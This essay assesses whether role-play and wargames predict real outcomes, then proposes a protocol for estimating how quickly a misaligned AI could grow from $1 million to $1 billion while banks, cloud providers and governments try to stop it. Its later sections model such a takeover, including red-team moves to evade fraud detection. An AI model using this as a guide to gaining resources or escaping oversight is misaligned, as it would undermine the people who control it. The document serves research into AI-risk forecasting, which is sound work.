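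Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 attempts. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including business students and police educators, how accurate each method would be, the median guess was higher for game theorists (50 percent) than for role-play (40 percent).

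A single role-play was still wrong almost four times in ten. The method became much more reliable when Green took the most common result from all the groups that played the same conflict. That result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' protest, where the government gave in to the artists but most groups expected a compromise.

### Why role-play did better

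Green's explanation is that acting out a conflict is more realistic than thinking about it. Someone predicting the nurses' dispute alone has to imagine how the managers would answer the first demand, how the nurses would reply, and so on. In a role-play, participants respond to each other directly and may become annoyed.

The evidence for why role-play predicts decisions better than unaided judgement is mostly indirect. Armstrong and a co-author found that people using their own judgement were no more accurate when given the role descriptions, so the extra reading doesn't seem to explain the difference. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found no sign that collaborating made forecasters more accurate either. That leaves the back-and-forth between people who want different things as the most likely cause.

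Expertise made little difference to accuracy. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were correct 38 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with more. In the steel company case, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" in eight groups and assigned the roles at random in the other nine. Five groups of each kind reached the real decision. Two groups of working negotiators, managers and mediators played the nurses' dispute for an hour and a half without settling it, though both picked the right answer when Green asked how it would have ended.

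People who run games for governments have often assumed that players need experience. A Horse of Peas, a blog about crisis games, quotes Bloomfield's view that having inexperienced people play decision-makers is good for teaching but has little value for policy. Experience may matter in some cases and not others, since most students can work out what an underpaid nurse wants but few know what a central bank can legally do over a weekend.

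### Objections to the experiments

The game theorists were unpaid volunteers, and Green found no evidence that any of them built a formal model. His study therefore compares role-play with game theorists' opinions more than with game theory itself. Green thinks they would have built models if models would have helped, but they might also have decided that building one was too much unpaid work.

The decision to drop one case deserves some suspicion. In that case, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The game theorists were right 84 percent of the time, against 76 percent for role-play, and it was the only case in which they did better. *Assessing Game Theory*, a commentary by Armstrong (2002), left it out because nobody in the role-play represented the other side, and Green did the same. That is a fair reason in a study of conflicts between parties, but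 Armstrong and Green excluded the case after seeing the results, and excluding it lowers the game theorists' average for the original cases from 37 to 28 percent. Armstrong also argued that the study's design favoured game theory, though he was hardly neutral, since Green had used his data.

Hindsight could also have helped, because Green and Armstrong wrote most of the lists of options after the conflicts were over. Someone who knows the ending may leave out plausible endings that didn't happen. Only the lists for the football and nurses' cases were written in advance. Role-play averaged 71 percent on those two cases and 59 percent on the other six, so hindsight probably doesn't explain its success.

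In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the commentators, Green (2002) maintained that none of their concerns undermined his preference for role-play. The strongest remaining doubt is that the sample has only eight conflicts, and nobody can show that they are typical. Green himself asked for tests on conflicts that were still unresolved.

### Vietnam in the Pentagon basement

Government wargames are longer and messier than Green's role-plays, and they have no control group. The SIGMA games on Vietnam are among the best-known apparent successes. The Pentagon ran them from 1962 to 1967, with players including National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy and Air Force General Curtis LeMay. A Blue team played the United States and its allies, a Red team played the communist side, and a group called Control supervised both.

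SIGMA II-64, played in September 1964, tested whether gradually heavier bombing of North Vietnam could win the war. The conclusion was that bombing would stiffen the North's will to resist. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the Blue team kept bombing without success across the SIGMA series, although the players, rules and scenarios changed. After the first game in 1962, the Red team explained that it had aimed to win even if that took years, while Blue seemed to be aiming not to lose.

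The United States began sustained bombing in 1965 and had about 500,000 troops in the Vietnam War by the end of 1967. Saigon fell in 1975. According to the Hoover Institution's account of a panel discussion (2024), the games indicated in advance the number of troops and the dates on which the bombing began and US Marines landed at Da Nang. The institution holds documents from six of the games.

A correct date is evidence that a game can help estimate speed only if it came from play, and designers can also write dates into the scenario. If Pentagon staff wrote in a landing because they knew of plans for one, the match shows only that they were well informed. The players were also among the officials who would advise on the real bombing, so a correct forecast of American decisions is less impressive than a correct forecast of Hanoi's. The finding about bombing is better evidence, because no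 one in the game controlled how North Vietnam would react.

Role-play may not have been necessary to reach SIGMA's forecast, though. A press report in the CIA's files, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, describes what appears to be a separate project from the same year. Officials from several agencies concluded that escalation would neither intimidate Hanoi nor save the government in Saigon. The project is described as a war game in the headline but as a study in the text. If it was an ordinary study, experts could reach the right answer by analysis, and SIGMA may mainly have collected what some of them already thought.

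The games affected some of the players. In 1964, Under Secretary of State George Ball asked his superior why the government was considering air attacks despite "a recently played war game that demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they gave too much to human emotion. A Horse of Peas (2009) recounts that one game ended with 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam after five years of fighting, which Bundy found "too harsh".

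LeMay was wrong about the war, but his complaint pointed to a real problem. Control had to judge how much bombing North Vietnam could stand, which was the question in dispute. Someone who disagreed with Control in 1964 could reasonably treat the result as Control's opinion, and nothing in the game would prove otherwise. The executives at Contact Energy also trusted their own beliefs over a result that contradicted them.

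Ball's later record shows why one correct forecast isn't enough to judge by. In a *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, he repeated that bombing North Vietnam could not win the war. He also wrote that sustained bombing would "more than likely" lead to war with China, which it did not.

### Refloating the fleet

In the summer of 2002, the US military held a very large exercise called Millennium Challenge. Its commander, General William Kernan, promised that the opposing side would be free to win. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who led that Red force, later said the event had turned into "a scripted exercise". Both statements appear in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), a blog post that quotes the Army Times.

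Van Riper avoided electronic eavesdropping by sending orders with motorcycle messengers and, according to an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, through the call to prayer from mosques. After Blue sent an ultimatum, he used small boats to find its fleet and then fired a large salvo of cruise missiles at it. Under the simulation's rules, the attack sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The managers paused the exercise, "refloated" the fleet and resumed. Van Riper stepped down after they restricted what Red could do.

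The organisers had a decent reason to restore the ships. The exercise was partly a test of how commanders' staffs would use intelligence pooled from every service, and the staffs could hardly practise without their fleet. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog's reconstruction, adds that the fleet was mostly defenceless and in a place where it wouldn't normally have been. The attack therefore partly exploited the way the organisers had set up the exercise. Still, the rest of the exercise should not have been called free play once the fleet was restored.

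No American fleet was sunk when the United States invaded Iraq the following spring, although the exercise is sometimes described as a prophecy that the Pentagon suppressed. Iraqi insurgents did later use crude weapons and simple communications effectively, which fits the exercise's general lesson about low-tech methods much better than it fits the sinking of a carrier.

An intervention like the managers' would ruin an estimate of speed. Suppose a bank catches the AI in the first hour of a four-hour session, and the facilitator rules that it escaped so that everyone can keep playing. If the AI then makes its first billion in two years of game time, the report will describe a two-year rise, even though the AI had lost before the facilitator's ruling.

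The declassified memo *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002) describes how its author, who also played a Red general, hid many of his plans from the ambassador playing Red's political leader. He suspected that the ambassador was hiding things from him too, and found out afterwards that he was right. No rule seems to have required this secrecy. An analyst working alone on Red's strategy would probably have treated Red as a single decision-maker.

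### Rehearsing the war with Japan

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College repeatedly played wargames of a war with Japan. The Hoover Institution describes these games as the college's main teaching method. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the plan for a Pacific war.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war with Japan, told students in 1960 that people had wargamed the conflict beforehand in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". Navy Matters' *War Games* (2013) gives a version of the remark that makes an exception for the kamikaze attacks late in the war, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

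Nimitz's praise is weaker evidence of prediction than it sounds. If hundreds of officers play a war in every way they can think of, some game will resemble almost anything that follows, even if nobody considered those events likely. Despite the games played in Newport, the fleet was unprepared for the attack on Pearl Harbor, which led to Nimitz's appointment. Another essay from the Hoover Institution calls it a "myth" that the college won the Pacific war simply by doing its job well.

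The games probably helped by training officers, which they could do even if their odds were wrong. An officer who has already lost several carriers in games may recognise trouble sooner and know what to try.

### Games that nobody remembers

People retell the stories of SIGMA, Millennium Challenge and the naval games because later events made them look accurate. If armed forces had played 1,000 games about possible wars and 2 percent closely matched later events by luck alone, there would be 20 impressive stories without any forecasting skill. Nobody knows the real numbers, because many games are secret and most are about wars that never happen. Games that wrongly predicted disaster are also easy to forget, because historians have no disaster to research.

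Even famous games included events that never happened, and these misses have been forgotten. At the Hoover panel, the audience voted on situations from the SIGMA games. In one, Ho Chi Minh, who led North Vietnam, gives a speech at the United Nations and shows photographs of bombed civilians, which he never did. Control may have added the speech as a surprise to test the players, but admirers who count the matching dates as successes should also count the speech as a miss.

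*Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) is a rare review of games that came out differently from a real war. In 2022, RAND's wargamers compared eight years of games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states with Russia's performance in Ukraine. They reported that the Russian army did much better in the games. The real army had supply problems almost from the start, and its equipment and training were worse than the games' designers had expected. The games often ended in hard-fought Russian victories on the battlefield, while the real war went on for years.

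The games were about another war, so this isn't quite a failed forecast. The designers had assumed that Moscow would prepare more seriously to fight NATO, and it might have done so. But the error was partly about speed, and came from assumptions about things like fuel and training. There was a similar flaw when ChatGPT played Russia against NATO officers, because Russia's equipment never broke down.

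### What would never occur to the players

Even a game that gets the odds wrong can help an analyst, because an opponent can make a move the analyst would never have thought of. Schelling made this point in a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), where he explained his remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. He granted that games also motivate people, help them remember maps, and let them try out policies they wouldn't yet want to propose seriously, but he thought none of these benefits led to results that ordinary analysis couldn't reach in principle.

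As a rough illustration, if each of ten players has an independent 20 percent chance of thinking of some trick, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of them will, compared with 20 percent for a single analyst. The gain is smaller if the players all went to the same college and read the same books, because their chances are then not independent. If none of them would ever consider the trick, adding more players like them doesn't help.

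A red team can come up with moves that one person would miss, but it may still overlook anything that none of its members would think of. The naval games had an opposing side and many players over many years, yet the players did not anticipate kamikaze attacks. The Americans playing Japan's officers probably relied on their own ideas of what a navy would ask of its pilots.

Umpires, managers or executives may also reject new ideas that an exercise produces. Van Riper's attack worked until the managers undid it, and Contact Energy's executives dismissed the behaviour that their own role-play produced. Organisers can keep such results by recording every move that surprised anyone, including those the umpire rejected, and asking outside specialists whether each would work.

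### Scoring forecasts against events

Forecasting tournaments deal with forgotten failures by collecting predictions in advance and scoring all of them. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency had teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. A common way to score such forecasts, for an event that happens, is:

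score = (1 − probability given to the event)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gave an 80 percent chance to an event that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 20 percent scores 0.64. One lucky guess makes little difference to an average over a hundred questions.

Green's results can be scored in a similar way by treating the share of forecasts that picked the real decision as the probability given to that decision. Averaged over the eight conflicts, role-play scores 0.18, the game theorists 0.53 and unaided judgement 0.51, where lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over the options would score 0.52. A tournament could therefore score role-play forecasts if several groups play the same conflict and someone writes down the possible outcomes first.

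SIGMA's conclusions are much harder to score, because "probably" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent and a "protracted" war has no specified length. Green's experiments don't show whether role-play would beat forecasters with a good tournament record, since he recruited people for their availability or their knowledge of conflicts and game theory.

Research on the validity of wargames often doesn't test whether they predict events. Averch and Lavin's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964) used three gaming experiments at RAND to compare players' decisions, and how far they escalated, with real crises. The more recent experiment by Lamparth and colleagues tested whether language models choose as human experts do, but not whether the experts choose as a real president would. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, told the SIGMA panel that predicting the future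 correctly doesn't make a game good or bad. She values games for what they reveal about the beliefs and reasoning behind decisions. That is reasonable for a historian studying Bundy, but anyone who quotes a game's timeline for an AI takeover is using the game as a forecast, so it is fair to judge it as one.

### What carries over to an AI's rise

The parties in Green's conflicts were all human. A student can guess fairly well how it feels to receive an insulting pay offer, and the guess improves when another student makes the offer in person. Nobody has comparable experience of being an AI system trying to get more computing power. Green's results therefore support using people to play the banks, officials and companies around an AI, but they don't support using either people or language models to play the AI itself.

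His participants also chose from at most six outcomes, and one meeting usually settled the matter. An AI's rise has no fixed list of outcomes and could involve dozens of decisions by people who never meet. An earlier review of role-playing found that it predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to a large change. The arrival of a powerful AI would be a large change, but it would involve many more than two parties.

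Long chains of decisions are a serious problem because errors compound. Suppose that a scenario of an AI's rise depends on 20 decisions by people, and that role-play predicts each one correctly seven times in eight, as Green's combined groups did. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is about 7 percent. If a single group predicts each decision with 62 percent accuracy, the chance is about one in 14,000. An estimate of the total time could still be accurate if the errors cancelled out, but one mispredicted decision could also end the AI's rise, for instance if a bank reported it in the first month.

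Role-play is more promising for single decisions. A group could play a bank's fraud team, its managers and a profitable customer whose paperwork looks odd, then choose whether to ignore the problem, ask for documents, freeze the account or call the police. Ten groups could play this in an afternoon. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict might cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, mostly for writing the description. Despite what he found about expertise, people who have worked in a bank would be a safer choice for this technical decision.

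Only one of his cases involved forecasting a length of time. In the football dispute, the options were no strike, a short one before the season, a medium one, and a long one that wiped out at least half of the regular season. The long strike happened. Most of the game theorists expected a strike but were evenly split over its length. Six of the ten role-play groups chose the long one. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single dispute with four possible answers, and it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

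## What the exercises share, where they differ, and how one could estimate speed

To estimate how fast an AI system could gain resources, an exercise needs someone to play the AI, opponents who can stop it, and a record of what the AI controls at the end of each turn. Several exercises have the player and the opponents, but none of their organisers has published such a record.

In two lesser-known games, several players share the role of the AI. D. Scott Phoenix designed The Endgame to present to AI executives at a conference. About 40 players take parts ranging from OpenAI to the Chinese government, and three of them play the AI together. *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced a role-playing game in which the players together play a single misaligned AI in the modern world, and the game master plays the humans who try to stop it.

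| Exercise | Who plays the AI | Starting point | Length | Umpire | Source of the AI's speed | Runs | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box games | One person | AI sealed in a computer | 2 hours or more | The gatekeeper, and the AI's player for any tests | None, since the rules skip delays | 5 by Yudkowsky | Who won |
| Intelligence Rising | Nobody | Companies and governments racing to build advanced AI | About 4½ hours | Facilitator, with rules and dice | The designers' technology tree, for AI research only | 43 in the main study | Facilitators' memories, with forms for 17 games |
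| AI Futures Project | One person | Superhuman coder in April 2027, with a stolen copy in China | 4 hours or more | Facilitator | The AI 2027 forecast | Over 30 | A short summary and some players' own accounts |
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody | Deadly cyberattack by AI agents | 2 hours | Nobody | The script | 4 | Notes on each session, compared in a report |
| The Endgame | Three people | Companies and governments racing to build advanced AI | 90 minutes | Game master | The game master's rulings | A playtest and a planned conference session | Players' own accounts |
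| The Treacherous Turn | All the players | The modern world | Varies | Game master, who also plays the humans | The rules and the game master | Unknown | Up to each group |

In most of these exercises, a forecast, a script or one person's rulings largely determine the AI's speed. This is fine for teaching people or exploring possibilities.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe E. M. Bartels's classification of policy games, which helps explain what the exercises lack. Some games are used to collect experts' ideas about how a problem works, some to look for new options, and some to judge players' actions against a standard. In others, the organizers change the conditions between games and compare the players' decisions. Estimating speed requires this last kind, because the time recorded in one game means little unless we know how it changes with a different AI, a more alert bank or a less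 generous umpire.

The exercises start from such different points that averaging their results would make no sense. A useful estimate needs a defined start and end, for instance the time an AI takes to grow its resources from $1 million to $1 billion. Different exercises could then cover different parts of an AI's rise, and someone could add up the times.

Most of the players also came because they were interested in AI. In Adler's game, they drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security, which prepares people well to advise a president but less well to work out how to get a suspicious payment past a bank.

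### Forty players in 90 minutes

A game designer who joined a playtest of The Endgame in Berkeley described a very loose set of rules. The game lasted three rounds. Each team had three players, and the teams included "Capital", for investors, and "The Public". Teams had no budgets and acted by announcing their moves. For example, OpenAI's players could release a new model, and China's players could launch a cyberattack. The game master then decided what happened.

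Some players weren't sure whether the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or criminals using a powerful model. The Public complained for two rounds and then tried something like a coup, which the game never resolved.

Without budgets, nobody can say when the AI's money doubled. The game designer wanted to limit each team by its chip-making capacity, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital, which would make it possible to count the AI's gains. He also suggested that the AI's players begin as spectators and gain abilities as companies release better models, until they become almost unstoppable. This second change would probably make a better game, but it would again fix much of the AI's speed in advance.

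One person who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise thought that The Endgame had taught them about as much in 90 minutes as the other had in more than six hours. This is plausible, because a player can learn within an hour how it feels to have too little time and too many rivals. The extra hours allow more turns and more careful rulings, which may teach the player little but matter a lot for estimating speed. Three rounds give only three measurements of what the AI controls, too few to tell whether its growth is speeding up or slowing down.

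Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a full-scale wargame can last more than a week, take a year or longer to plan, and need several umpires and notetakers. They suggest using quick decision games, which take an hour or two, to develop longer exercises. To estimate speed, organisers could use short games to find out which moves red teams usually try, then research those moves' odds of success before running a longer game.

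### Who should take part

The people who propose the AI's moves should know how to carry them out. A security specialist knows which stolen passwords are worth having, and someone who has investigated money laundering knows what leads a bank to report a customer's activity. For persuasion, a fundraiser, a recruiter or a political campaigner would probably be more useful than an AI researcher. The team also needs somebody who works with current models every day and knows what they do badly.

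Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players' backgrounds strongly affected how they played. People with technical backgrounds often focused on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. A red team made up only of AI researchers may therefore conclude that an AI would gain power mainly by doing AI research.

Experts separate from the players and the facilitator should set the odds that each move succeeds. Wargamers call such a group a "white cell" and use it when they need objective rulings or when players might distrust the facilitator. In a game about an AI gaining resources and influence, the group could include a bank's compliance officer, a fraud detective and someone who handles abuse reports at a cloud provider. They should judge each move without knowing how the game is going, because an umpire who knows that three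 banks in a row have turned the AI away may let the fourth accept it to keep the game interesting.

Officials should play the government's response, using only the powers they have in real life. A half-hour discussion in a game is a poor guide to how long a government takes to act, so the organisers should ask the officials how long real cases took. If an agency's last three urgent court orders took two, five and nine days, the organisers can draw the delay in the game from those figures.

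Government officials can't represent the whole response on their own, though. According to Smith and colleagues, participants in Robot Insurgency pointed out that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks to find out what the AI was doing. A bank or cloud provider might also be the first to notice anything, so people from those companies should play too.

Forecasters, preferably with good records in tournaments, should give probabilities before and after the game. For example, they might estimate how likely an AI with the given starting resources is to reach $1 billion within a year. If they move from 10 to 25 percent afterwards, the game has changed their estimates but not necessarily made them more accurate. A second group of forecasters could read the rules and the experts' odds but not see the game. If they also moved to 25 percent, the reading probably caused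 the change, and the organisers could have skipped the day-long game.

Both groups should also forecast some real events whose outcomes will be known soon, such as whether a cloud provider will report within a year that it closed accounts an AI agent had opened by itself. Nobody can score a forecast about a fictional AI, but scoring these would show whether watching the game made people's forecasts more accurate.

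### Why the red team should not set its own odds

A red team that wants to win has a reason to overstate its chances. Even an honest team with the most expertise in the room will tend to overestimate the plan it chooses.

Suppose the team considers ten plans, each with a true 50 percent chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by 15 percentage points in either direction. If it picks the plan that looks best, that plan will seem, on average, to have a 73 percent chance, though it is no better than the other nine. In the shell-company game, the AI would take about 41 months to reach its goal at 73 percent but 60 months at the true 50 percent. Experts who see only the chosen plan will make errors too, but those errors didn't affect which plan was chosen, so the selection doesn't inflate their estimates.

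The language models that Epstein tested as umpires were more optimistic than the players, so handing the decision to someone else doesn't guarantee better estimates of the odds. The organisers should first check the experts' estimates against real cases.

The red team should still explain why it expects a plan to work, since it may know something the experts don't. It can also write down its own estimate of the plan's chance of success, which the umpires don't see. If the team says 80 percent and the experts say 30, the disagreement is worth investigating, perhaps by asking a bank.

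### A controlled comparison of red teams

To find out whether something makes an AI faster, organisers need to compare teams that differ only in that respect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study from another field, shows how they could do this. It tested whether chatbots helped people in the role of terrorists plan an attack. The models date from the summer of 2023, so the findings are weak evidence about today's AI, but the design is still useful.

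Twelve teams of three people wrote plans for four fictional groups of attackers. For each group, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a chatbot. The researchers assigned this access at random. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

Eight other experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, with four judging the biology and four judging the practical side of the operation. They first scored the plans alone. Then, at a two-day meeting, the expert who had given a plan its lowest score explained why, followed by the one who had given it the highest. The others added anything those two had missed, and everyone scored the plan again.

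Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two kinds of score and took the square root. A plan that scored 5 on one and 1 on the other therefore got 2.2, less than a plan that scored 3 on both. The same method would suit an AI's plans for making money, because an otherwise brilliant business should score low if the police would close it in its first week.

Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about one point. Mouton and colleagues estimate that detecting a 0.22-point difference would take ten times as many teams. Halving the difference to be detected usually quadruples the sample needed, which suggests about twenty times as many.

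The choice of people seems to have mattered more than the chatbots. Two extra teams with practical experience, but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, came last and third from last among the 15. Another extra team, made up of experts at getting chatbots to ignore their safeguards, came first, apparently mainly because they read the scientific literature carefully. The comparison is a little unfair, because this team started late, only four experts scored its plan, and its plan didn't go through the meeting, where the other plans lost more than half a point on average. Walsh (2024) argued that the study's limitations made it more useful for shaping later research than for drawing firm conclusions.

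In an exercise about speed, organisers could randomly give half of the red teams the best current AI models and compare how quickly the experts think each team's plans would work. This would help with the problem that players have to portray an AI smarter than themselves, since a large gap would suggest that unaided players make the AI too slow. The experts must not know which teams had help, so an editor could rewrite all the plans in the same style. Otherwise, length, fluency and neat headings might reveal which teams used AI.

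Since teams differ so much, each team should play twice, once with AI and once without, using two different scenarios in random order. The organisers could then compare each team with itself.

### Two numbers that decide the answer

Suppose an AI system has $1 million and needs $1 billion, a 1,000-fold increase. The simplest model needs only two numbers from the umpire. One is g, the number of times the AI's resources multiply each month, and the other is s, the chance each month that somebody stops it. With ln for the natural logarithm:

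months needed = ln 1,000 ÷ ln g

chance of getting there = (1 − s)^(months needed)

The figures below are invented, apart from the arithmetic.

| | Resources grow 1.5 times a month | 2 times a month | 3 times a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months needed | 17 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Chance of getting there if s is 5% | 42% | 60% | 72% |
| Chance of getting there if s is 10% | 17% | 35% | 52% |
| Chance of getting there if s is 20% | 2% | 11% | 25% |

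The umpire's assumptions can move the AI's chance of winning from 2 to 72 percent before anyone plays a turn. At a 10 percent risk, the AI wins more often than not if the umpire assumes its money triples each month, but loses five times out of six if the umpire assumes it grows by half. Two umpires who chose these different growth rates might still find each other's figures reasonable.

All three growth rates are fast compared with what real systems have done. GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending machine business grew by a factor of about 1.33 a month over a year. If an AI could sustain that rate, which a single vending machine couldn't, it would need 24 months to reach the target. At a 10 percent monthly risk, it would succeed only 8 percent of the time.

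The model also treats both numbers as constant, whereas a game can show how they change. A richer AI may run out of easy opportunities and attract more attention, and both sides can change the numbers by what they do. Suppose the red team can triple its money each month with a 20 percent monthly risk of failure, or grow it by half with a 5 percent risk. The faster plan would take about six months to reach the billion and work only 25 percent of the time, while the slower one would take 17 months and work 42 percent of the time. A patient AI would choose the slower plan, so it would reach the billion almost a year later than the fastest possible growth suggests. If the players representing the banks then start sharing warnings, the slower plan may become riskier too. In such a game, experts supply the odds for each situation, and the players' choices determine which situations arise.

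Organisers who report only the games in which the AI succeeds would make it look faster than it is, because fast-growing AIs are more likely to finish before anyone stops them. Suppose the three growth rates are equally likely and the AI has a 10 percent risk of being stopped each month. The AI would need 11.1 months on average if no one stopped it, but the average among the games in which it succeeds is only 9.3 months. Reporting only those games would also leave out the two thirds in which the AI fails.

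Reporting the chance of success by a given date is better. In this example, the AI has a 29 percent chance of reaching $1 billion within 12 months and a 34 percent chance of ever reaching it. An official can use those figures without knowing anything about the game, as long as the report includes the range of odds the experts gave.

### What a few runs can show

Suppose an event never occurs in n independent games. The highest frequency that is still reasonably consistent with this, using the usual 95 percent standard, is:

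highest plausible frequency = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

If an event never occurs in four games, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its probability per game is 53 percent. An event with that probability would still be absent from all four games one time in 20. The bound falls to 6.7 percent with 43 games and to 1 percent with about 300.

Robot Insurgency had only four runs, so half of all such groups could suggest a response that none of its groups did. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends only once they have enough runs of a single scenario, which seems right. No team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment over an imminent safety concern, but teams might still delay in about one game in 15, even if all 43 games had been independent and had reached the point of deciding whether to delay.

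The rates of events that do occur are also hard to estimate. If the "few" AI Futures Project games that escalated to a third world war were three out of 30, the true rate in such games could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent.

Comparisons need even more games. Suppose a new warning system for banks reduces the AI's success rate from 52 to 35 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, an organiser would need about 130 games with the system and 130 without. With 12 players and four hours per game, the games would take more than 12,000 hours of players' time.

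These calculations all assume that the games are independent, but games that share a facilitator are not. For example, a facilitator who believes that banks are careless will let the AI open accounts in every game. To illustrate the effect roughly, suppose that each of the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran about 14 of the 43 games, and that results under the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The 43 games would then provide as much information as about 12 independent ones, and the highest plausible frequency of an event that never occurred would rise from 6.7 to about 22 percent.

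A shared scenario is a worse problem because it affects every game. If researchers ran Robot Insurgency with a thousand groups, they would learn more about how officials react, but they still wouldn't learn whether an AI could spread around the world in a week.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players knew more about AI risk when they arrived as the years went by, so a game from 2020 and one from 2024 had different kinds of players. An organiser who pools their results averages over a change that may itself be interesting.

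Organisers can get more from a small number of games by separating the players' decisions from the dice. Before each roll, the players could write down what they would do if the move succeeded, if it failed, and if someone noticed it. A computer could then use these instructions to replay the game thousands of times with new dice rolls. This removes much of the luck from the result, though the players can't plan for everything and may decide more calmly in advance than they would in the moment. The computer should use each expert's odds separately. If one expert's odds give a median of eight months and another's give 40, the organisers should publish both, because an average of 24 would hide the experts' disagreement, which is the most important finding.

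### A protocol

A serious attempt would not have to cost more than existing work. Twenty-four games of four hours, with 12 participants each, would take about 1,150 hours of people's time. RAND's Day After exercises had already used more than 1,400 by October 2025. Researching the odds would cost extra, and 24 games would reveal only large differences between conditions. The organisers could proceed as follows:

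1. Fix the thresholds before anyone plays. For example, the AI reaches one threshold when it has $1 billion that it can spend and another when it controls 1 percent of the world's compute. It has lost if its opponents take away 90 percent of what it had and it doesn't recover within a year.
2. Run a few short games to find the moves that red teams make most often. Have the experts set odds for these moves, using tests of real AI systems and records of real fraud where they exist, and publish every expert's figures before the main games. When a player tries something new, each expert writes down a figure privately before anyone rolls the dice.
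3. Collect the forecasters' probabilities, both from those who will watch the games and from those who will only read the material.
4. Vary the starting point. The AI could begin inside a company's data centre or on a few rented computers, with today's measured abilities or much greater ones, against banks and cloud providers that expect an attack or don't. That makes eight combinations, with three games for each, and the organisers should assign the teams to them at random.
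5. Rotate the facilitators and the experts, so that no one person's opinions affect all the games. Afterwards, give the record of moves to a second group of experts and see how much the times change.
6. At the end of each turn, write down what the AI controls, both as an amount and as a share of the world total, and what its opponents know. Nobody rescues an AI that its opponents have stopped. If the group wants to keep playing, the rest of the session counts as training.
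7. Ask the forecasters again, and report the AI's chance of reaching each threshold by a given date, separately for each expert's odds.
8. Announce the full list of games in advance and publish the result of every one, including any that the organisers abandoned or found dull. They can keep a dangerous method secret and still publish how long it took and whether it worked.
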